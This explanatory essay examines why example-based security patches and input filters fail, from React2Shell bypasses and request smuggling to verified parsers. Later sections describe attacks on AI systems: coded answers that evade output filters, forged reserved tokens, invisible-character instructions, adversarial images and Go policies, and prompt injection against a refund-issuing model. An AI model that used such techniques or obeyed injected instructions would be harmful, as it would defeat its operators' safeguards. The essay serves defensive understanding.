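React is a popular tool for building web pages, and its Server Components feature lets part of a page run on the server. On 3 December 2025 the React team disclosed that a single crafted request could make such a server run an attacker's code. The server rebuilt objects from data in the request without checking them properly. The flaw had the same severity score as Log4Shell, 10 out of 10, but defenders were better prepared. The large hosting companies learned of it in advance and had protections running before the announcement, according to *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* by Vercel, which maintains the widely used React framework Next.js.

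Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, reports on the website *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a working public exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counts 582 million matches with its filter rules in the first nine days. That number overstates the danger because many of the requests came from scanning tools, including some that security companies run to find vulnerable sites.

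Vercel expected people to look for ways past its filter, so it offered $50,000 for each new technique. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers. It accepted 38, which covered 20 distinct techniques, and paid out $1 million. One participating researcher put the number of techniques at 23, in a passage quoted by mtlynch, in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*. Vercel updated its filter 20 times in the first 48 hours and cut its average response time from two hours to thirty minutes. It turned every confirmed bypass into an automatic test, so that a later change to the filter couldn't reopen it unnoticed, as had happened to WebKit's patch.

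Most of the reports came on the first day, but later ones were more sophisticated. One technique made the server decode the same text repeatedly, so attackers could get past a filter that handled a fixed number of layers by adding one more. Vercel responded by decoding until nothing was left to decode, which blocked all disguises of that kind. Another technique reached the same dangerous function without using the text that filters were searching for. Vercel could block it by looking for signs of an earlier step in the attack, but this was another pattern taken from a known example. Hacktron, whose researchers took part, attributes such failures to filters and servers interpreting the same request differently.

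Vercel also added a protection inside the running application. The exploit depended on a JavaScript feature that turns text into executable code, and Vercel disabled this feature while React was building a page. A trial found no legitimate application that used it there. Disguising the attack doesn't defeat this protection, because it acts on what the server is about to do, after all the decoding. It also logs every attack that gets past the filter, so Vercel can count the misses. Based on these logs, Vercel says the filter was highly effective, but it doesn't publish the number.

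Researchers found more faults in the same part of React within days. One could expose a program's source code, and another could freeze the server. The first fix for the freezing fault was incomplete and needed a further patch, CVE-2025-67779. Cloudflare treats both faults as distinct from React2Shell, so they are not evidence that anyone got around the original patch. More faults followed in May 2026, but according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), rules written for earlier flaws already covered the new denial-of-service attacks. A filter rule can therefore catch a variant its author hadn't seen, if the rule matches something the variant also needs.

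Some companies say that learned detectors did better still. Check Point reports that its learned filter blocked public React2Shell exploits in internal tests without any rule for that flaw, and open-appsec, a related open-source project, makes a similar claim. These results suggest that the filters could recognise the attack without a new rule, but the exploits were already public when tested, so the results don't show that the filters stopped a real attack before the flaw was known. There is even less evidence for Log4Shell. Cloudflare cites it as a reason to add a learned score to its rules, but the attacks that Cloudflare (2024) says the score later detected were on a different product, Ivanti Connect Secure.

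### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a general version of this problem on the website Arbital and called it the "nearest unblocked strategy". He was concerned about an AI system whose designers forbid one harmful way of reaching its goal, but the argument applies to anyone who searches for the best available option.

An optimiser, whether a person or a system, picks the action with the highest value to it. If a defender forbids a set of actions that includes this one, the optimiser picks the best action still allowed. Similar actions usually have almost the same value, so the new choice is likely to fall just outside the ban. If the defender designed the ban to cover the harm already seen, the new choice will probably do much the same harm.

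Each time Microsoft blocked one untracked variable, the group attacking Internet Explorer moved to another and kept the rest of its exploit. A bypass can appear so soon after a patch because most of the attacker's earlier work is still usable.

But the argument assumes that some action outside B is still worthwhile for the attacker. Under Lowe's assumptions, his repair leaves no such action for an intruder who wants to pose as Alice, and a parameterised query leaves none for SQL injection through a value. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust patches based on examples, but it does not apply to a patch that removes the root cause of the harm.

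An attacker who can no longer use one class of flaw can switch to another, though this takes some effort. Google counted 26 zero-days in browsers in 2021 and 15 in 2022. It attributes the drop partly to stronger browser defences and partly to attackers moving to exploits that need no click from the victim, which usually target other parts of the device. Charrier and colleagues report that by 2025 browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days, while business software and equipment made up 48%. The yearly total stayed between 60 and 100. Attackers may also have become better at hiding, so the fall in browser attacks could be smaller than it looks.

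The move took attackers extra effort. Several phone attacks that researchers uncovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws to do what fewer might once have done. Other attackers found easier targets. SQL injection was common among the flaws they exploited in business equipment that year, decades after developers learned how to prevent it. These attackers' nearest unblocked strategy was to find a product whose makers hadn't used the known fix.

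Human attackers also search less thoroughly than an ideal optimiser would. Many kept sending undisguised Log4j attacks after filters began blocking them. A partial fix can stop these attackers even if it would not stop a more determined one.

### Does patching use up the supply of flaws?

If software contains a limited number of flaws, each complete patch leaves fewer for attackers. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether this matters in practice. Suppose a program has 5,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and defenders find and fix 50 of them. The chance that they have fixed the one flaw a particular attacker knows about is 1%. Attackers can also learn from each published patch how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it.

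Rescorla looked at how quickly people had found flaws in several programs over the years. If the programs were running out of flaws, discoveries should have slowed. He couldn't rule out that the rate was constant, and he found little evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software noticeably better.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 versions of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They separated flaws in the original code from flaws introduced by later changes, which could have hidden any improvement in the old code. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent, but slowly. Half of those flaws stayed undiscovered for at least 2.6 years, and 62% of all the flaws reported during the study had been there from the start.

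The two findings are compatible. Rescorla's data couldn't show depletion, and Ozment and Schechter found it by looking only at code that had stopped changing. But their result comes from one unusually careful project, so it is weak evidence about a product whose developers add features every month.

A central assumption in Rescorla's argument is that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw. Google later reported seeing more cases in 2022 in which two attackers used the same flaw, or in which a researcher reported a flaw that attackers turned out to be using. It couldn't measure how often this happens. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, both sides will tend to find those first, and a patch is then more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker has also found.

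Similar mistakes often occur close together, so a patch that corrects one can lead attackers to the others. Stone recommends that defenders search for the others before publishing the patch, and that they let the person who reported the flaw check the proposed fix.

### Faster exploits and automatic patches

Publishing a patch starts a race between attackers and defenders, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. AI can now do much of this work. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2026) describes how Akamai security researchers used a tool called PatchDiff-AI to find the root cause of a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in February 2026. They then matched the flaw to an exploit that a Russian state group was already using. Such a tool can help defenders check whether a patch is complete, but it can also help attackers build an exploit or look for a variant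 of the flaw.

Figures on the speed of exploitation also support this conclusion. The security company DeepStrike cites estimates from Google's Mandiant unit that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. Mandiant's 2026 report puts the average at minus seven days, which means that exploitation typically began before there was a patch. Attackers can't study a patch before it exists, however, so the negative figure reflects the number of zero-days more than the speed at which attackers study patches. React2Shell, which took 30 hours, is a clearer example of that speed. Charrier and colleagues also report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by many separate groups is shrinking.

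Shorter deadlines make it tempting to release a narrow patch at once and look for the root cause later. Google acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw thoroughly. Log4j's developers faced this choice in December 2021, when they rushed out a fix and had to correct it three days later.

AI systems that write patches could ease the conflict. In August 2025, at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them. Because the flaws were planted, the organisers knew what the systems should find, but the results are a limited guide to whether a patch also stops variants of an attack. A patch can stop a known crash and keep the program working normally without fixing the root cause. To check for this, testers have to attack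 the patched program with inputs that the patch's author, human or AI, hasn't seen.

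## When is it enough to check the input?

Vercel and Cloudflare had to keep updating their React2Shell filters, but plenty of input checks never need an update. A check in front of an unchanged program is enough when three things are true:

1. For every possible input, the checker can decide whether it belongs to the accepted set V.
2. No input in V makes the program behind the checker do harm.
3. The checker and the program read every input in V the same way.

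Let p(x) be the checker's reading of an input x, and q(x) the program's reading. The checker establishes that p(x) is safe to act on, but the program acts on q(x). If p(x) = q(x) for every x in V, the program acts only on safe readings.

The argument fails if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. If the checker can't decide about some inputs, it will run forever on them or give wrong answers. Developers can often avoid this by shrinking V so that the checker refuses any input it can't classify within a time limit, but this rejects some honest users' inputs. If V contains a harmful input, the attacker can send it, as the employee did with nine valid $100 claims. If the checker and the program read an input differently, the checker has approved something other than what the program will do. PostgreSQL's escaping functions failed in this way on badly encoded text.

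The conditions must hold for every program that an input reaches. A login name that is harmless to a website can still be dangerous when Log4j records it.

### A delivery date and a complaint

Suppose a furniture shop's website asks for a delivery date within the next twelve months, written as year, month and day. V has at most 366 members, and a checker can look each one up in a calendar. The worst any of them can do is book a van for an inconvenient day, and a developer can check this by running the booking program on all 366. The fixed order also prevents misreading, since 03/04/2027 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. Better still, the checker can pass on the date as three numbers, so no other program has to interpret the original text.

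The same check would not be enough for a date of birth on a site that sells alcohol. A fifteen-year-old can type an adult's date of birth, and it would pass the check just as a real adult's would.

Suppose the shop also has a complaints box that accepts up to 2,000 characters, and a language model that reads the complaints and can issue refunds. A checker can easily count the characters, and a fixed encoding ensures that the checker and the model receive the same ones. But some complaints that pass the check are harmful, even though they have the same form as honest ones. A fraudster whose table arrived intact can write the same sentence as a customer whose table arrived broken. Another fraudster can add text that the model treats as an instruction from the shop.

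If the program only stored complaints for a clerk to read, the check could be enough. The shop could also replace the text box with a menu of five common problems, which would stop anyone from giving the model instructions. But customers with any other problem couldn't report it, and the fraudster with the intact table could still choose "arrived broken".

### What each kind of list has to prove

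To rely on an allow-list, the developer has to show that everything on it is harmless. A deny-list is usually much harder to justify, because the developer has to show the same for every input not on the list, and those inputs are so numerous. For example, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a misspelled word can get past a filter for forbidden words and still carry its harmful meaning. Patterns that a program generates from captured attacks have the same weakness.

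A deny-list can still be complete if the dangerous inputs form a known, finite set. For example, if a program treats only one character as a command, a checker that rejects that character covers every case.

### Inputs as a formal language

Language-theoretic security is a research programme that aims to make inputs simple enough to check. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and colleagues, 2011), one of its founding works, treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a precise grammar. A parser built from this grammar can then accept or reject the whole input before the rest of the program acts on any of it. Many programs instead have handwritten checks scattered through their code, and later parts rely on properties that no earlier check established.

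The more complex the language, the more powerful the parser has to be. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a date. Brackets nested to any depth need a parser that can keep track of how many are open, which a standard regular expression can't do. Most network protocols are more complex still because they contain length fields, whose values determine where other parts end. The most complex languages can describe any computation, and a parser for one of these may never finish on an invalid input. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the simplest language that does the job and a parser no more powerful than that language needs.

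A simple language also makes it easier to show that two parsers agree. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars define the same language if both are deterministic context-free, a class that includes the SQL grammars of PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite. For more complex grammars, no algorithm can decide this in general. Sassaman and colleagues use this result to argue against putting a monitor in front of a weak program. The monitor has to parse each input exactly as the program does, so its designers have replaced the problem of validating inputs with that of proving two parsers equivalent.

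They also criticise a common reading of Postel's law, the advice to internet engineers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Lenient programs work together more easily, but each is lenient in its own way, so they interpret malformed messages differently.

An incomplete input check can be useful even when the language is too complex to decide. The Log4j filters were far from complete but still blocked thousands of requests a minute. A checker can also accept only a simpler part of the language. Sassaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no "80/20" solution is possible for such a language. A simple grammar can make inputs decidable and their interpretation consistent, but those inputs can still be harmful.

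### When two servers disagree

Large websites usually pass each request through several servers. One at the front may apply firewall rules, while one at the back produces the answer. Many requests can share a connection, so each server has to work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's main protocol that nearly every server still supports, has two ways to mark the end. The sender can state the total length of the request's content in advance, or send the content in pieces, each preceded by its length.

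An attacker can send a request in which the two methods conflict. If the front server follows one and the back server follows the other, the front server may read a single harmless request where the back server reads two. The firewall then never checks the second request, which may be for a page it was supposed to block. Researchers first documented this attack, called request smuggling, in 2005.

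*RFC 9112*, the HTTP/1.1 standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, has a rule for requests that give both a total length and the length of each piece. The lengths of the pieces override the total, and the server must close the connection after it responds. The standard forbids senders from giving both, but it still allows servers to process such a request because early programs sent content in pieces along with an estimated total, which the recipient used for a progress bar.

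The rule works only if every server on the path follows it, and people disagree about how far servers can be relied on to do so. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Matykiewicz, 2025) presents the view of James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, that servers can't reliably tell where HTTP/1.1 requests begin and end. Jeffries (2025) replied in *What about http 1 must die?*, on the mailing list of Squid, a program that relays web traffic. Jeffries described these as theoretical flaws that might occur in badly designed software, and said that following the standard closes a number of them.

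*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes an AI system that tested 30,000 websites whose owners allowed such testing and found about 700 vulnerable to these flaws. Jeffries may be right that carefully written software avoids many of them, but a site's owner needs every server on the path to run such software.

Servers can also interpret the same request as being for different pages or sites. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can expose private data. A server that stores copies of public files reads a request as being for an image, while the server behind it reads the same request as being for a customer's account page. The first server then stores the account page as though it were a public image, and anyone can fetch it. A digital signature on the request doesn't prevent this, because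 nobody has altered the request. Newer versions of HTTP prevent the basic form of smuggling but not these other differences in interpretation.

Topcuoglu and colleagues argue that no check at a single server can solve the problem, because that server has no information about how the others read the request. In their defence, each server attaches an unforgeable record of how it read the address, the site name and the length. The next server compares the record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. The researchers built versions for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare. Because the servers compare readings of each request as it arrives, nobody has to prove that two servers would read all possible requests the same way.

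AI developers face a similar problem with pickle, a Python format that many of them use to share models. Loading a pickle file can run code, so scanners inspect these files first, but programs that read the format don't always interpret a file the same way. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies differential testing, which gives the same input to several implementations and compares the results. A difference may reveal a way past a scanner. If the test finds no difference, the implementations may still interpret an untested file differently.

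### What a verified parser guarantees

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a parser with a machine-checked proof. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that generates such parsers from a description of a message format. Let s be the function that turns a message into bytes, and p the parser that turns bytes back into a message or reports an error. The proof establishes that p(s(m)) = m for every valid message m, so the parser recovers exactly what the sender wrote. It also establishes that if p accepts two inputs x and y and p(x) = p(y), then x = y, so each message has only one valid form in bytes. Finally, it shows that the parser never uses memory outside the area meant for it.

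Well-known failures show why these properties matter. Heartbleed, a memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL, was caused by a badly checked length field and affected up to 55% of the most popular websites. In another case, programs that verified digital signatures ignored extra bytes after the signed content, which let attackers forge signatures. Ramananandro and colleagues report that this attack has reappeared in dozens of implementations. Bitcoin once allowed several valid forms of the same transaction, each with a different identifier, so someone could make a completed payment look as though it had failed.

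Different uses need different guarantees. *VUPER* (2026) describes a verified parser for a format used in mobile networks. The parser may leave part of the input unread, because leftover bits don't change the decoded message. That is reasonable for decoding, but a signature check that ignored leftover bits would repeat the mistake that helped the forgers.

EverParse proves that the code it generates matches a formal specification, which it derives from the developer's description of the format. The proof doesn't show that this description matches the published standard. Some standards are also ambiguous. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, one message can hold several kinds of content but has no label to show which kind it holds, and an attack exploited this ambiguity.

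Verified parsers are fast enough for heavy use. The abstract of a talk, also titled *EverParse*, reports that code from the tool parses every network packet passing through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, before any other code does. Coverage of other formats is still growing. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) extends the method to messages nested inside other messages, if a parser can check them with a fixed amount of working memory. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* lists a library for the data format CBOR that doesn't yet handle numbers with a decimal point.

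If the checker and the program use the same verified parser, they will read each message the same way. But a valid message can still carry a harmful request, such as a command to delete a server's files.

### What no checker can decide

Some inputs are programs, such as email attachments and browser scripts. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it could ever delete a file it didn't create. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

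In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) gave a more direct proof that no detector can always tell whether a program is a virus, meaning one that spreads by copying itself into other programs. If such a detector D existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D classifies it as harmless. D would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if D classified it as harmless and wouldn't spread if D classified it as a virus.

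These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but not one whose mistakes are all false alarms or all missed viruses. A computer that runs only thirty approved programs will block Cohen's self-contradicting program and every other unlisted virus, but it will also block many harmless programs. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, but that some virus can evade any given detector. He suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses to catch many viruses.

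The theorems also don't apply to a delivery date, which isn't a program. Strictly speaking, they don't apply to real computers either, because a machine with finite memory has only finitely many states. But there are far too many states to check them all, so this exception rarely helps a defender.

### Can a filter judge what a text means?

Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They prove that a filter that examines only a model's output can't reliably decide whether the output's meaning is permissible. If the filter allows some texts and forbids others, there is a reversible code that turns some forbidden texts into allowed ones. A user can ask the model to answer in this code and then decode the answer. A filter that must forbid everything a user might be able to decode into something forbidden therefore has to forbid either every text or none.

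The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter has no information about which code the user has in mind. In 2023 models often made mistakes in such tasks, though Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a tool for running programs could do better. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that also examines the user's request, and such a filter might block requests for coded answers. An attacker also needs a code whose results look acceptable. Ordinary encryption produces gibberish, which a filter can block if the application has no use for it. The theorem therefore shows that output filtering alone can't be guaranteed to catch every attack, but it doesn't show how many real attacks a filter would miss.

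A user can also split a harmful task into harmless parts and ask for each one in a separate conversation, much as the employee split a $900 claim. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect this. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much may not need the model.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an allow-list of approved templates, a filter that can give guarantees. For example, an email assistant might be able to report only that a named person wants a meeting on a certain date about a certain topic. A developer can check every template in advance. The date slot is as easy to check as the furniture shop's form, but the topic slot is free text and needs its own protection. The assistant is also far less useful than one that can write any sentence.

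### Where input checks can protect a language model

A program called a tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before a language model receives it. Chat systems reserve some tokens to mark structure, such as the start of the user's turn. If the tokenizer produced these reserved tokens from text a user typed, the user could forge a message from the developer.

The developer defined the reserved tokens and has a complete list of them, so a deny-list can work here. The tokenizer can refuse text that spells out a reserved token, or encode the spelling as ordinary characters. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, reports an error on such text by default. The tokenizer is the safest place to enforce the rule, because the model receives exactly the tokens it produces and doesn't interpret the text again. A separate filter that deletes spelled-out reserved tokens has to search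 again after each deletion, because the text on either side can join to spell a new one.

This closes the channel completely, because no user's text can produce a reserved token. But someone can still claim in ordinary words to be the developer, and a model may treat the claim as true.

A check can also block invisible characters. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, includes characters that don't show on screen but still reach the model, so they can carry instructions that a human reader would not see. Because the standard lists all its characters, a developer can remove the invisible ones or accept only the characters that the application needs. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian and several Indian scripts use them to control how letters join, and the emoji for the Scottish flag contains several. A developer can allow these only in the sequences where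 they belong. Nobody can then use the removed characters to hide a message, but a web page can still hide ordinary letters by displaying them in white on a white background.

Screening for suspicious phrases offers no such guarantee. David C warns developers against it because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack.

### Cleaning up images

A format check can reject a damaged file that might crash the program that opens it, but it can't detect whether a picture will fool the model. An altered photograph of a stop sign is still a valid image, so it passes the check.

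Some researchers therefore tried to clean images before classifying them. They reasoned that an attacker's changes are often too small for people to notice, so removing fine detail might remove the attack. In 2017 Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths neighbouring pixels. Their system compared the model's predictions for the original and squeezed images and flagged the input if they differed too much. Other researchers tried JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail.

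These methods worked well against images that attackers had made without considering the clean-up. Later in 2017, Warren He and colleagues designed attacks specifically for feature squeezing and got past it with only small changes to the images. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked a set of clean-up methods that included compression and reduced the protected model's accuracy on altered images to zero.

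Cleaning reduces the number of different images that can reach the model, but some of those images may still fool it, and an attacker can search for them. Even when images are only 28 by 28 pixels and the defender reduces them to pure black and white, about 10²³⁶ different images are possible. That is too many for anyone to test, unlike the furniture shop's 366 dates.

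## Can a learned model be patched when it has no rules to change?

Cleaning up an image does not change the classifier, so the defender could try to correct the classifier instead. Lowe could point to a message that lacked a name, and Log4j's developers could point to the code that carried out lookups. But a defender can't point to a similar flaw in a neural network, because the network learned its behavior in training and nobody wrote the part that fails.

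A network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, has 727,626 of these adjustable numbers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. Nobody can name the wrong weight, because nobody specified what any one weight should be, and the same weights also help to classify many other pictures.

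### A model with two features

Suppose an insurer's model computes two numbers from each claim, x1 and x2, and flags the claim as fraudulent when x1 + x2 exceeds 3. The model misses a fraudulent claim at (1.2, 1.6) because the sum is only 2.8. Lowering the threshold to 2.7 catches this claim, but the model still misses a similar fraud at (1.2, 1.4), where the sum is 2.6, and it now flags an honest claim at (1.5, 1.3) that it used to pass.

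No threshold can separate the fraud at (1.2, 1.6) from the honest claim, because both add up to 2.8. The insurer could add an exception for the exact point (1.2, 1.6), but a fraudster could get around it by changing the claim slightly. The insurer could instead give x2 more weight than x1, but that tilts the whole dividing line and changes the result for claims that have little to do with the fraud. With two features, the insurer can at least draw the line and see which claims change sides. Nobody can draw an image classifier's boundary, because its input space has a dimension for every colour value of every pixel.

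### Adversarial training

The most common repair is to train the model further on attacks, each labelled with the correct answer. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the aim of this adversarial training as a contest between two players:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input and y for its correct label. The attacker may add to x any change δ from a permitted set S, such as changes too small for a person to notice. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses the δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and the defender chooses the weights that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the training data.

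The worst δ depends on the weights, so it changes whenever the defender adjusts them. After the insurer lowers its threshold to 2.7, the claim at (1.2, 1.6) is no longer an attack, and a list of old attacks may not include (1.2, 1.4). The training program therefore has to attack the current model, adjust the weights and repeat, thousands of times. This takes a lot of computation because every step includes a search for an attack.

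This training protects only against the kinds of attack that the search can find. For a large network, nobody can compute the true maximum, so the program uses the strongest attack it finds in the time available. It also searches only within S. If S contains only small changes to pixels, the model isn't trained on rotated pictures or stop signs with stickers on them. An attacker who writes to a chatbot can type anything, so no natural S is both small enough to search and large enough to cover real attacks.

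### The attack on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go should be an easy case for this method. The rules define exactly who has won, each player has at most a few hundred possible moves per turn, and the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to its weights.

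A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used in its training. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without its usual look-ahead search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers added ordinary code that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the outcome. KataGo could no longer lose by passing too early, and it played about as well as before. They could write this patch because passing is a single, identifiable move and they could state when it was safe.

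The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but human experts learned the trick from its games and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

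### Three defences for Go

Whether a ring of stones is in danger depends on the rest of the board, so there is no single move to forbid. Instead, KataGo's developer changed its training in December 2022 so that a small share of practice games, 0.08% at first, started from hand-written positions containing such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

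The original attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo before this training and none afterwards. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version of KataGo, and its win rate rose back to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker only had to vary its old strategy slightly. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from newer attackers to the training. Another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

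The December 2023 version of KataGo also had an unrelated weakness. An attacker could get KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

Next, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race, in which they repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The last attacker, which it had not trained against, used 26% as much computing power as the defence and beat it in up to 90% of games. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% as much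 computing power as the defence.

The remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It beat professionals in two games out of three. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it, but won 78% after further training. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore such positions.

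The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and contents. These differences are minor to a human player, who can avoid all such rings after understanding the danger once. KataGo was trained with a precise goal and plenty of examples, but it learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks is the bottleneck, because it took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

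### Repairs that come with a proof

Unlike adversarial training, provable repair guarantees that the model will get at least the listed attacks right. The defender lists the inputs that the network must handle correctly, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change to the weights that achieves this.

Changing a network's weights is difficult because each weight affects both when a unit switches from zero to a positive output and how strongly the unit responds once it is on. As a weight changes, units switch on and off, and the output changes in a complicated way. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines only which units are on. The other uses those settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy. If the repair is limited to one layer, the output for each input then changes in direct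 proportion to the change in the weights.

That makes the repair a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

minimise the size of Δ, subject to A(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ b for every listed input x

Δ is the change to the weights, N(x) is the old output for x, and J describes how the change affects that output. A and b define the requirements for the output, such as "fox squirrel" scoring higher than every other label. If no change to that layer can meet all the requirements, the algorithm proves that none exists.

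The insurer can use the same method. It lists the fraud at (1.2, 1.6), which must score above 3, and the honest claim at (1.5, 1.3), which must not. If we measure a repair by the total change to the two weights, the smallest one keeps the weight on x1 the same and raises the weight on x2 from 1 to just over 1.125. With a weight of 1.13, the fraud scores 3.008 and the honest claim 2.969, so the model gets both right, which no change of threshold could do. But the fraud at (1.2, 1.4), which the insurer didn't list, scores 2.782 and still gets through. An honest claim at (0.5, 2.3), which the old model passed, now scores 3.099, so the model flags it.

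On real networks, repair had smaller side effects than ordinary retraining. Sotoudeh and Thakur used 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. SqueezeNet had labelled 18.6% of them correctly, and the repair corrected the rest in under ten minutes. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13 after retraining on the same 752 photographs.

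The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if they lie on a line or a flat surface. The researchers repaired a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions so that it met a safety requirement everywhere on ten flat slices of its input space. The repair also corrected 95% of 5,466 violations outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 cases that had been right. This is close to a real patch, but the network had only 13,350 weights and five inputs, and its correct behavior could be stated in numbers.

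Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, extend the guarantees to text by repairing small transformers that classify sentences. Their method corrects every listed attack and preserves the answers on a second list of ordinary inputs. It also computes a safe distance around each corrected input within which the answer can't change. The calculation relies on an approximation, so they check the result on the actual network. The repaired models resisted unlisted attacks up to 18.8 percentage points better than models repaired by conventional training. However, the safe distance applies to the numbers that reach the repaired layer, and replacing one word with a synonym could change those numbers by more than that distance.

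*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies, for small networks, that an edit has removed a skill for every possible sequence of tokens and for small shifts in the numbers that represent them. It also proves that no finite set of input-output tests can certify such a removal for a deterministic model, because another model could give the same answers to every test and still have the skill. A defender who needs certainty therefore has to analyse the weights, which nobody can yet do exactly for a large language model.

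### No boundary between data and instructions

For prompt injection, it is hard even to say which inputs are malicious. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the fault as a formula. A developer writes a prompt p, an outsider supplies data d, and the model F computes F(p‖d), where ‖ means that the program joins the two into a single string. A parameterised database query, by contrast, keeps the developer's command separate from the outsider's data.

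A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He sees training a model to prioritize its instructions, or marking which text is data, as attempts to add that distinction on top of the technology.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into using its special privileges on their behalf when they lack those privileges themselves. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He concludes that developers can only make attacks rarer and less damaging, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

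### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers have tried to train the missing boundary into the model. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this was the first attempt to solve the problem by training. OpenAI's current hierarchy gives the model provider's system message the highest priority, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and text from tools, such as web pages and search results.

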